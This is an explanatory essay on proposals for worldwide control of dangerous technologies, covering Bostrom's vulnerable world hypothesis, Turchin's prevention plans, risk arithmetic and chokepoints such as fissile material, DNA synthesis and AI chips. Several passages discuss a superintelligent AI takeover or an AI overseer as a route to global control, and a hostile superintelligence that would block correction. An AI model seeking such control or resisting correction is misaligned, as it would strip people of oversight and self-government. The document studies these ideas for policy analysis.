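# Global Control of Dangerous Technologies by Treaty, Automated Monitoring or Superhuman AI

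## Why global control has been proposed, and the three routes to it

Global control of dangerous technologies means a worldwide arrangement that can detect and stop a catastrophic use of a technology anywhere on Earth. No such arrangement exists, but governments have built partial ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and treaties of 1972 and 1993 ban biological and chemical weapons. These arrangements bind states, and the nuclear one also depends on bomb material being very hard to make. Since the 1980s, a small number of philosophers, computer scientists and futurists have argued that later technologies may lack this barrier. Their usual examples are engineered viruses and advanced AI. If a few people could cause a global catastrophe cheaply, or if a state could gain by causing one, a system that caught most violations in most countries would not be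 enough. These writers have therefore proposed systems that would cover everyone, through a treaty, automated monitoring, or an AI more capable than any human.

### Dangerous technologies and dangerous actors

*Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Turchin, 2018) divides the problem into actors and technologies. A catastrophe happens when a dangerous actor gets hold of a dangerous technology, so prevention means keeping the two apart. For example, a terrorist might obtain a lethal virus, a dictator might start building a doomsday machine, or a programmer might overrate his ability to control an AI.

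Progress makes this harder because technologies become more destructive and, as they get cheaper, more people can afford them. Shovelain and Turchin (2018) estimate the second effect in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft. Wealth in the United States roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.59, so halving the price of a device about triples the number of people who can buy it (2^1.59 ≈ 3). The exponent describes the richest part of the population, so the estimate suits an expensive laboratory instrument better than a mail-order kit, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. The new buyers don't have to be malicious to be dangerous. Shovelain and Turchin think the most dangerous case is the rational risk-taker who underestimates the harm, so a control system looking only for terrorists would miss much of what it was built to stop.

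Turchin defines control as the ability to monitor sources of risk, foresee what they could lead to, and act on them. It has to be global, because any territory outside it becomes a haven for work that everyone else forbids. States would ordinarily do the enforcing at home, but their control over their own territory varies greatly, and some of them (rogue states, failed states, would-be superpowers) need controlling themselves. Even with complete coverage, dangerous work can be hard to recognize. A scientist making a safe viral vector, a modified virus that carries genes into cells, may look to an observer much like one making a dangerous influenza.

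### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument that the world may need such control comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can invent technologies but cannot un-invent them.

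Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only large organizations can produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but he could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and other physicists would discover the method anyway. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would try to guess the reason. After several cities had been destroyed, it could confiscate glass and batteries and punish possession with death, using informants and police raids to enforce the ban. Bostrom calls that the optimistic version. In the pessimistic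 one, order collapses and the destruction ends only when nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed ever to have had one, because the material for a bomb is hard to produce, which nobody knew in advance.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly the present one, has three features:

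- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

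Bostrom then sorts the ways in which a technology could bring down a world of this kind.

| Type | What makes devastation likely | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | "Easy nukes" |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so | "Safe first strike": nuclear rivals can find and destroy each other's arsenals, so whoever attacks first survives |
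| 2b | A great many actors have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up | "Worse global warming": greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C |
| 0 | The technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead in ignorance | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the Earth |

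The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as a Type 1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the case may fall short of Type 1. If the same effort produces a pathogen that can kill billions, the case qualifies even if only one group succeeds. Weapons designers have already made the kind of error that Type 0 involves. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

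### Why policing, why governance, and why sometimes both

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. He thinks two of them, restricting technology and changing what people want, are too weak to serve as general solutions. Stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, makes sense but mostly delays the danger.

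Changing people's motives does little against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. Nobody knows how many people in the residual it would take to devastate civilization with a technology that does not exist yet. The number might be anywhere from one to a hundred thousand, a range of five powers of ten, and Bostrom treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by 0.3 of a power of ten, so the chance that this takes it below the number needed is about 6 percent.

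That leaves policing and governance. Under a Type 1 vulnerability, the threat comes from individuals whom punishment does not deter. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion. The state has to catch them while they are still preparing, so it has to watch everyone closely enough to notice. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" for this purpose, a system of wearable cameras and microphones.

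Domestic surveillance does not help much with "safe first strike", where the states themselves are the danger. Bostrom thinks it could even make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments with firm control over their own populations. This case needs an authority above the states that can order them to dismantle the weapons and verify that they have. "Worse global warming" also calls mainly for governance, because emissions build up slowly, officials can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape punishment.

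Some vulnerabilities need both policing and global governance. If one malicious person could use a pathogen to kill billions, every state has to police its own population. If a single state declines, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, the rest of the world remains exposed, so somebody has to be able to compel that state. The world would then treat a well-governed democracy much as it now treats a failed state that shelters pirates. This is probably the paper's most uncomfortable implication for a designer, and it follows quite directly from the premises. Type 0 vulnerabilities fit the scheme least well. More caution by whoever makes the discovery could help, but only if less careful actors do not rush in afterward. Bostrom says only that policing and governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities.

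Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He names several drawbacks of global control, including that surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion and that a world government, once captured, might never permit an alternative, but he leaves it to others to weigh them. The paper therefore gives one reason for global control, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. It supports the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could end in devastation, but not the power to police opinion or ordinary crime. It also does not require that the power be legitimate. Bostrom notes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

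### Earlier proposals

Proposals for global control predate the hypothesis. In 1946 the United States submitted the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan, which grew out of a proposal that states hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency, was never adopted. Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, expected bans on research into AI and nanotechnology (the building of machines from individual molecules) to fail. He proposed "active shields", automated systems that protect without threatening anyone, such as an orbital defense that fires only at massed missiles and cannot identify whose they are. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, thought the shields were as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop, since a nanotechnological immune system could attack the biosphere it was meant to protect. He called instead for relinquishment,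 in which people would give up the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them, with verification on an unprecedented scale. In a reply the same year, Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, held that the technologies were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and oversight. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, contributed the most general concept in this literature, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, used the case against relinquishment to argue for a machine overseer. If the United States stopped developing AI, he wrote, China and Russia would see an opportunity, and regulators are too slow to enforce even a selective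 ban. He suggested building an AI somewhat smarter than people, with strict limits on how far it improves itself, to keep watch over technology for a fixed period.

### The three routes

Shovelain and Turchin propose a global control system based on international agreements, monitoring by narrow AI, or superhuman AI. Whatever its basis, the system would license a limited number of actors to use a dangerous technology and make sure they follow safety rules. It would have to be global, intelligent enough to recognize dangerous work early, and powerful enough to enforce the law.

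The first route is international agreement, in which states accept common limits, allow checks on one another and act together against violators. This is easiest when the dangerous technology depends on a chokepoint, a scarce and visible input that nobody can do without. Enriched uranium is the classic example. For advanced AI, the leading candidate is the AI chip, a processor that does the arithmetic of AI very fast and in bulk. Developers train the largest systems on many thousands of these chips. A system's scale is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it, so a treaty could set a limit in FLOP. For biology, the candidate is DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to a sequence that the customer specifies. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide it as a service, so that laboratories would not own the machines.

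The second route is monitoring by narrow AI, which is AI built for a limited task, such as comparing DNA orders with a list of dangerous sequences or flagging suspicious behavior in video. This is attractive because no police force could read all the data that a whole population produces. Turchin also argues in *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) that the overseer need not be a superintelligence, and that if it were one, people would again face the problem of controlling it.

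The third route hands oversight to a superhuman AI, or superintelligence, which substantially outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Today's large language models do not yet meet this definition, although they can do far more than a limited task. Goertzel's AI Nanny belongs on this route, but he wanted its intelligence to be only moderately above the human level.

The three routes differ in what they provide. An agreement establishes who has authority, but not who or what does the monitoring. Narrow AI can do the monitoring, but somebody has to own it. Only a superhuman AI might supply both the judgment and the power. A proposal to monitor laboratories with narrow AI is therefore incomplete until it names the government or agency that receives the alerts. It matters greatly who controls the AI. In one scenario in Shovelain and Turchin's draft, a single country uses an advantage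 in narrow AI to impose its rule on everyone else, in a process that "may look like a world war".

### Peaceful and revolutionary solutions

Turchin's classification of prevention plans covers how a control system comes about. Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe, Plan B is to survive it in bunkers, submarines or space colonies, and Plan C is to leave records for whoever comes next. Plan D collects improbable ideas, such as asking aliens for help, and a last group contains harmful plans, such as deliberate depopulation. Turchin guesses that some version of Plan A has a 10 percent chance of success and Plan B a 1 percent chance. These figures are not based on a model, and they are useful mainly as a sign of how little confidence a sympathetic author has in any of the plans.

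Within Plan A, Turchin separates peaceful solutions from revolutionary ones. One peaceful solution is a stronger United Nations, which states would build in steps, from joint research to international law to a global authority for preventing risks. The other is decentralized monitoring, in which citizens and organizations monitor each other. He thinks this adapts faster to new dangers than governments do, but it is weak against anyone determined to keep a secret. The revolutionary solutions are a takeover by a superintelligent AI with benevolent goals, and a totalitarian world government that emerges from a world war or the use of a superweapon. Turchin lists the totalitarian government without advocating it, and considers both revolutionary solutions riskier from the outset. He points out that superintelligent AI is both the best instrument for preventing risks and the greatest risk. An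 AI takeover would have to work the first time, because a hostile superintelligence would not allow a second attempt.

The same route can fall on either side of this division. Goertzel, for example, thought that an AI Nanny could be built either by one party acting without permission or by the most powerful governments working together.

Turchin claims that all variants of Plan A lead to almost the same result, a global control system that combines surveillance with some form of AI. They differ only in whether the center of the system is a superintelligence, a narrow AI fed by a large array of sensors, or a distributed network of AIs. He gives little argument for this claim, but the reasoning is easy to supply. If anybody might be the dangerous actor, the system has to watch everybody, and only software can process that much information. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global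 Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, reach a similar conclusion starting from a treaty. A UN agency for AI modeled on the IAEA would need much tighter and faster controls than the IAEA's, and the power to use force, which would in effect make it a world government whose only purpose is to contain AI.

The claim seems too strong in general. It depends on the dangerous technology being cheap and its ingredients common. Where a weapon requires a rare ingredient, inspectors can monitor that ingredient instead of the population, as they do with uranium. Turchin and colleagues look for a similar input for AI and find that chip factories are the scarcest, with about 200 in the world at the time, though they warn that existing chips might be enough. Preventing Bostrom's "worse global warming" would not require constant surveillance of individuals either. The three routes probably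 do converge in the worst case, a full Type 1 vulnerability, but in less severe cases a designer has some choice about how much surveillance to build.

Turchin thinks international control is best suited to the near future and to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which governments already understand. He prefers superintelligence for dangerous AI, nanotechnology and advanced biotechnology, and for a world in which progress keeps accelerating. He recommends starting with public awareness, then moving to cooperation among states alongside decentralized monitoring, then to a democratic "super UN", and only later to an AI Nanny that is neither superintelligent nor able to improve itself. A note posted with Shovelain and Turchin's draft on an online forum ranked AI and warfare with billions of drones above all other risks. By Turchin's earlier matching of plans to dangers, a treaty is not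 the best tool for AI.

### The order of a designer's tasks

Waiting for the danger to appear is a poor plan under any of the three routes. Bostrom points out that a discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, while a surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly speeds up research, superintelligence might solve some of the resulting problems, but others will arrive before it does, and agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

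The tasks come in a rough order, because each answer limits the next. A designer first has to know how reliable control must be, since a system that has to stop every attempt for a century will differ greatly from one that has to stop most attempts for ten years. The required reliability affects what to control, whether materials, machines, knowledge or people. Controls on any of these affect states unequally, so the next task is to bring states into an agreement and keep them there. They will not stay for long without a way to check that the others comply, so the designer has to choose between human inspectors, narrow AI and superhuman AI to do the checking. Violations then have to be detected and responded to within the breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and its success. The last task is to keep the people or machines in charge from abusing the system. It comes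 last only because a designer has to know what powers the system holds before limiting them, and the limits have to be in place before anyone switches it on.

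## Working out how reliable control would have to be

A designer can turn the fear of a catastrophe into a requirement with four numbers. Let N be the number of actors able to cause the catastrophe, p the chance that any one of them attempts it in a given year, d the share of attempts that the control system stops, and T the number of years civilization has to get through. The capable actors make N·p attempts a year on average, so over the whole period about N·p·(1−d)·T attempts get past the system. If attempts are rare and independent, and each one that gets past succeeds, the chance of escaping all of them is about

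exp(−N·p·(1−d)·T)

This is the standard Poisson formula for the chance that a rare event never happens, given the average number of times it happens. When that average is one, the chance of escape is about 37 percent.

Suppose that a million people can make a pandemic pathogen and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying. That gives an average of one attempt a year, or 100 in a century. For a 99 percent chance that none succeeds in that century, the expected number of successes must be no more than about 0.01, so the control system has to stop 99.99 percent of attempts. If it stopped 99 percent, the chance would fall to 37 percent, and if it stopped 90 percent, to about one in 22,000.

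Only the product of N, p and T matters, so reducing any one of them by a factor of ten lets the system miss a share of attempts ten times as large.

| Capable actors (N) | Yearly chance that each attempts it (p) | Expected attempts in a century | Share to stop for a 99% chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.01 | None |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 99% |
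| 1 million | 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 100 | 99.99% |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 800 | 99.999% |

Modest control is enough when only a thousand specialists have a technology, which is why a chokepoint is so valuable. It is also enough when a million people have it, if they are a thousand times less inclined to attack than in the worked case.

The formula assumes that one success is fatal. That fits a pathogen that kills billions, but with "easy nukes" one success destroys one city. If a system stopped 90 of 100 such attempts in a century, the world would lose about ten cities, which would be horrifying but short of what Bostrom calls devastation. The formula also overstates safety because it treats misses as unrelated, when a real system may have a flaw that works for everyone who finds it. If there is a 2 percent chance that such a flaw exists and somebody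 exploits it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe cannot exceed 98 percent, however well the system does on average. Even the average miss rate would be hard to prove. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than one attempt in 10,000, testers would have to stage about 30,000 realistic mock attempts, and the system would have to catch every one. A system tuned to miss so few attempts would also raise many false alarms.

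### An estimate from biotechnology

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used nearly the same model to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. It estimates how long a civilization lasts once many people can end it. E is the number of entities able to do so, and P is the yearly chance that each one does. The chance of surviving y years is (1−P)^(Ey), which for small P is almost exactly the formula above with no control system. The median lifespan is about 0.7/(E·P) years. Planners should worry long before then, because the accumulated risk reaches 1 percent after about a seventieth of that time and 5 percent after about a thirteenth.

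To get a sense of E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles on genetic techniques. He counted about 1.56 million author names from 2008 to 2015, of which almost 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If a few discoveries enabled just 10,000 people to end civilization, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance per year of doing so, the risk would reach 1 percent in ten years. Sotos also imagines hospitals that tailor viruses to individual cancer patients and employ perhaps a million people to engineer them. P would then have to be under one in a billion to keep the risk below 1 percent per decade, and he suspects human nature does not allow that.

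People who publish on genetic techniques could not necessarily make a pandemic, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. His values for P are also assumptions. The count can still be used to see how the required reliability changes with the number of capable people. With 180,000 capable actors and a p of one in a million, a control system would have to stop about 99.94 percent of attempts over a century. If only one in a hundred of those authors were capable, stopping 94 percent would be enough. Growth in E makes the requirement stricter. When E rises by 1 percent a year, a median lifespan of 600 years shrinks to about 190.

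Results of this kind also depend on what counts as the end. Sotos generalized a 2013 model by Cooper in which each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. Cooper found that humanity would last 8,000 years on average before fewer than 4,000 people remained, but the same numbers imply about three attacks on the first day.

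### When nobody knows the size of the threat

Nobody knows N or p to within a factor of ten, and this uncertainty changes how much we should expect each countermeasure to reduce the risk. In the formula, halving p halves the expected number of successes, so a 1 percent risk falls to half a percent. This seems to contradict Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5 or 10 percent of the risk.

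The two differ because the formula treats the size of the threat as known, whereas Bostrom treats it as uncertain. He assigns about the same probability to each tenfold range in the number of attackers needed for devastation (a uniform prior on a logarithmic scale). Halving the residual is a small step on that scale, so it seldom changes the outcome.

The same assumption can go into the reliability formula. If the expected number of attempts in a century lies anywhere between 0.01 and 1,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, the chance of catastrophe with no control is about 65 percent. Halving the number of attempts lowers it to 59 percent. A system that stops 90 percent of attempts lowers it to 45 percent, one that stops 99 percent to 25 percent, one that stops 99.9 percent to 7 percent, and one that stops 99.99 percent to just under 1 percent. Improving a system from 99 to 99.9 percent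 therefore reduces the risk by about 18 percentage points, almost as much as the 20 points gained by introducing a system that stops 90 percent.

The range here is only an illustration, and Bostrom presents his prior as arguable. If evidence showed that the true figure was about one attempt per century, halving it would cut the risk from 63 to 39 percent, and changing people's motives would look much more attractive. Bostrom allows for a similar case, in which a technology may at first be usable only by specialists in certain laboratories. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then reduce the risk noticeably for a few years.

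### Is anyone both willing and able?

The requirement of 99.99 percent depends on some people being both able and willing to cause a catastrophe. An obvious objection is that such people are very rare, and no one has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. Few people want to destroy civilization, and there is little reason to expect those who do to be unusually competent. Most terrorists want something that a ruined world could not give them, so governments can deter them or bargain with them.

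Bostrom replies that some capable groups, such as al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Sotos also includes folly, mental illness, ineptitude and unsafe design in P, so malice isn't necessary. The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifty years without a success rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a rate above six per century, and only for the technology of those years. These arguments show that p is above zero, but not that it is anywhere near one in a million. The skeptics have a point here, because a much lower p would make 90 percent control sufficient.

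Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of such people. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. If it cut the fraction of attempts that go undetected by a factor of ten but provoked ten times as many attempts, just as many would go undetected.

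A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković gives no figures. Bostrom's arithmetic also counts against the idea. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 percent of the risk, doubling it adds about as little. The effect would matter only if repression multiplied the residual many times over. Ćirković presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and he recommends deradicalization partly to buy time.

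### Does defense keep pace with attack?

The calculation so far assumes that every attempt that gets past the system succeeds. If only a share s of them do, the exponent becomes −N·p·(1−d)·s·T, and anything that lowers s makes policing easier. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that no invention is a "recipe for ruin" on its own. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade, and whether a virus starts a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters.

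A more optimistic view is that every dangerous technology may have an antidote, such as a vaccine that costs less than the infection it prevents. If so, faster research in all directions would shorten the dangerous period between each technology and its antidote, and slowing research out of caution would mostly delay the antidotes.

Even after an antidote is invented, it has to reach nearly everyone, while an attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place. Sotos writes that defenders must detect the outbreak, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and distribute them, all before the disease takes hold. The next attack may need a different remedy. Influenza A has a genome of about 14,000 nucleotides, the chemical letters of its genetic code, so there are some 880 million ways to change two of them. Only a small fraction of these variants would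 behave differently, but that could still be a great many. Sotos calculates that if a million different attacks were possible and each took a year to counter, a civilization could remain exposed for a million years. Faster research helps only to the extent that testing, production and distribution speed up too.

This argument is strong against vaccines but weaker against general defenses such as air filters, which don't have to be designed for a particular virus. The question therefore seems open for biology. Bostrom suspects that adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. Even if most dangerous technologies have timely antidotes, one exception is enough for the hypothesis to hold.

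### Is the dangerous invention inevitable?

Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. He took this for granted for most of his life but now doubts it. He thinks of the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum.

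One argument for a friendly world is that, if a simple recipe for ruin existed, natural processes would already have produced it. Nielsen answers that natural processes produce configurations at random from an enormous number of possibilities, whereas a scientist who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous ones. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium, each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. Fire would be unknown there and would seem impossible until chemists learned to start one, and it could then spread across the sands. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The example makes it plausible that ruin can be both easy and unsuspected, but it doesn't show whether this is true of Earth.

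A designer can express this doubt as q, the chance that the dangerous technology appears at all. If we assume for simplicity that any appearance comes at the start of the period, the overall chance of escaping catastrophe is (1−q) + q·exp(−N·p·(1−d)·T). In the worked case, someone who is 90 percent sure that the technology will never appear (q = 10 percent) should still want a system that stops 99.9 percent of attempts. The requirement disappears only when q falls to 1 percent.

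Ćirković questions inevitability for a different reason. He argues that technologies build on one another, so invention is not really a lottery, and researchers could chart the "tech tree", find the dangerous branches and avoid them. He compares them to a good mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing the specification of every part. His view has some historical support. H. G. Wells described nuclear war in a 1914 novel, nineteen years before Szilard conceived the chain reaction, and Szilard took inspiration from it. But Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy said "the bomb will never go off" about the atomic project, even though he had taught physics and chemistry.

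Even a good map would show malicious readers where to look, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself spread dangerous information. A map also would not stop anyone from pursuing a dangerous branch. If a branch is dangerous enough, keeping every laboratory in every country away from it would still require global control, although the controllers could watch one field of research instead of the whole population.

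### Alternatives that need no global control

Four other approaches could lower the risk without a worldwide authority. They affect different parts of the calculation, and none addresses all of Bostrom's types of vulnerability.

| Approach | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential technological development | Delays the rise in N until defenses are ready | Type 1 if attack keeps its advantage permanently; Type 2a if rivals refuse to slow down; Type 2b if the harmful activity is already profitable; Type 0 if nobody suspects the danger |
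| Defensive technology | Lowers s | Type 1 attacks that the defenses do not fit; most of Types 2a and 2b; Type 0 |
| Citizen monitoring | Raises d | Type 1 attackers who work alone; Type 2a and 2b, where exposure does not remove the incentive; Type 0, where nobody is breaking a rule |
| Resilience | Lowers s and limits the damage | Any type, if the harm is too great for recovery |

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, describe the first approach as changing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks of others. They model it on governments' preferential support for low-emission technologies. They find the approach workable in some cases, and suggest that it could guide research funding and regulation, particularly in synthetic biology and AI. Bostrom says, for example, that scientists should not work on separating uranium isotopes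 by laser, because it could make bomb material easier to produce. Even if somebody else will do the work anyway, he argues, a month's delay can matter if the technology adds risk every month until a defense exists.

Such restraint is uneven, however. A ban on laser separation would bind companies that want cheap reactor fuel more tightly than a government that wants a bomb. Markets also do not reliably supply protective technologies, because safety is largely a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, perhaps including a danger tax on AI. He notes that Bostrom does not solve the problem of incentives, and neither does the programmer Vitalik Buterin, whose "d/acc" manifesto calls for a similar emphasis on defense.

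Defensive technology is most useful in combination with policing. If the police stop 99 percent of attempts and defenses defeat 99 percent of the rest, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. That meets the requirement of the worked case, although neither layer is close to perfect. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker clever enough to evade the police may also choose a pathogen that the defenses miss. Between states, defense can make matters worse, because a country with a good missile shield has less to fear from striking first.

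Citizen monitoring relies on colleagues, neighbors and whistleblowers. It can work well in a laboratory, where other people understand what they are seeing, and badly against someone working alone at home. Bostrom sketches a hybrid in which software sends suspicious video, with identities removed, to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it if at least ten vote to investigate. If each citizen had a one in five chance of recognizing a real danger, and all judged independently, the panel would miss about one case in 400, which is impressive for amateurs but more than twenty times the miss rate the worked case allows. The scheme also needs cameras everywhere. Nielsen's suggestion, "provably beneficial surveillance", is also more a gentler form of control than an alternative to it. He wants strong guarantees that a system suppresses catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free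 as they are today, and he thinks designers have hardly explored the possibilities.

Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* makes the case for resilience by adding a fifth vulnerability to Bostrom's four. Harmless inventions can accumulate into a system so interdependent that it collapses without a black ball or an attacker. If a system needs all of its 100 parts and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the system has an almost 10 percent chance of failing. Real supply chains contain dependencies that nobody planned. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers found that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Partial precautions can make the eventual collapse larger, because when failures are rare, people build more on a weak foundation.

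Manheim shows more convincingly that such a collapse is possible than that it is inevitable. His argument assumes that people keep favouring efficiency over robustness in at least one critical system, that they cannot return to simpler methods and that failures spread. He acknowledges that computer networks are a counterexample, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. Still, if he is even partly right, perfect policing would not reduce this risk. A company can at worst go out of business, so it has no reason to pay to protect everyone who depends on it. Manheim therefore wants research funders to invest in technologies that make the whole system more robust.

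## Choosing which materials, machines and knowledge to control

A chokepoint keeps the number of capable actors small, so the rest of the control system can be less reliable. A good chokepoint is an input that passes five tests. It must be necessary, scarce enough that there are few places to watch, and visible to outsiders when somebody makes, moves or uses it. It must also be hard to replace, because violators will start looking for a substitute as soon as the controls begin. Finally, it must be separable from harmless use, because otherwise the controls will either stop ordinary work or let violators disguise their work as harmless. Fissile material, synthetic DNA and AI chips score very differently on these tests.

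| Test | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA and the machines that make it | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes | Only for some pathogens | Yes for the most capable models, but in shrinking amounts |
| Scarce | Yes | No | Chips are common, but few companies can make them |
| Visible | Mostly | Only to the seller, if there is one | Large data centers are, small clusters are not |
| Hard to replace | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
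| Separable from harmless use | Largely, by level of enrichment | Yes, where scientists know what a sequence does | Chips are easy to tell apart, but their uses are not |

### Uranium, DNA and chips

Nobody has found a substitute for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon in eighty years. The IAEA measures these materials in "significant quantities", the approximate amounts from which somebody might make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich it further. An inspector can use these figures to convert a gap in a plant's accounts into a number of possible bombs. The figures are not especially cautious, since the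 Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

Even this chokepoint has weaknesses. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4 or 5 percent for power stations can also enrich it to 90 percent for bombs, and reaching the lower level takes more than half of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Centrifuges also use a small fraction of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion plants consumed, which makes a secret plant much easier to hide.

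Synthetic DNA is a considerably weaker point of control. In 2002 researchers in New York State announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail, so guarding samples of a virus was no longer enough. Controlling DNA synthesis isn't enough either, because many pathogens are available from infected animals, patients and laboratory freezers. Synthesis is necessary only for viruses that are extinct in the wild, such as smallpox, or that somebody has designed. Those may well be the most dangerous ones, so synthesis is still worth controlling.

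Viruses also have no equivalent of uranium's "significant quantity", because they copy themselves and a tiny sample can grow into an unlimited supply. A laboratory that buys a benchtop synthesizer can make its own DNA instead of ordering it, and no outside company then sees the sequence unless regulators require the machine to check it. But DNA is easier to control than uranium in one respect, because an order for DNA completely describes what the customer wants. A supplier can therefore refuse the dangerous orders and fill the rest, provided somebody knows which sequences are dangerous.

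AI chips fall between the two. Leading AI laboratories spend a large part of their budgets on computation, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives two good reasons for this. More computation has reliably produced more capable models, and it lets researchers test more ideas. The supply chain is very narrow. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors in them. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own emerging supply chain, so production is already less concentrated than it was.

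Scher and colleagues would control the sale of chipmaking equipment more strictly than the sale of chips, because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for much longer. An AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip by its large, fast memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Telling whether the chip is running an existing model or training a new one is harder and requires monitoring on site.

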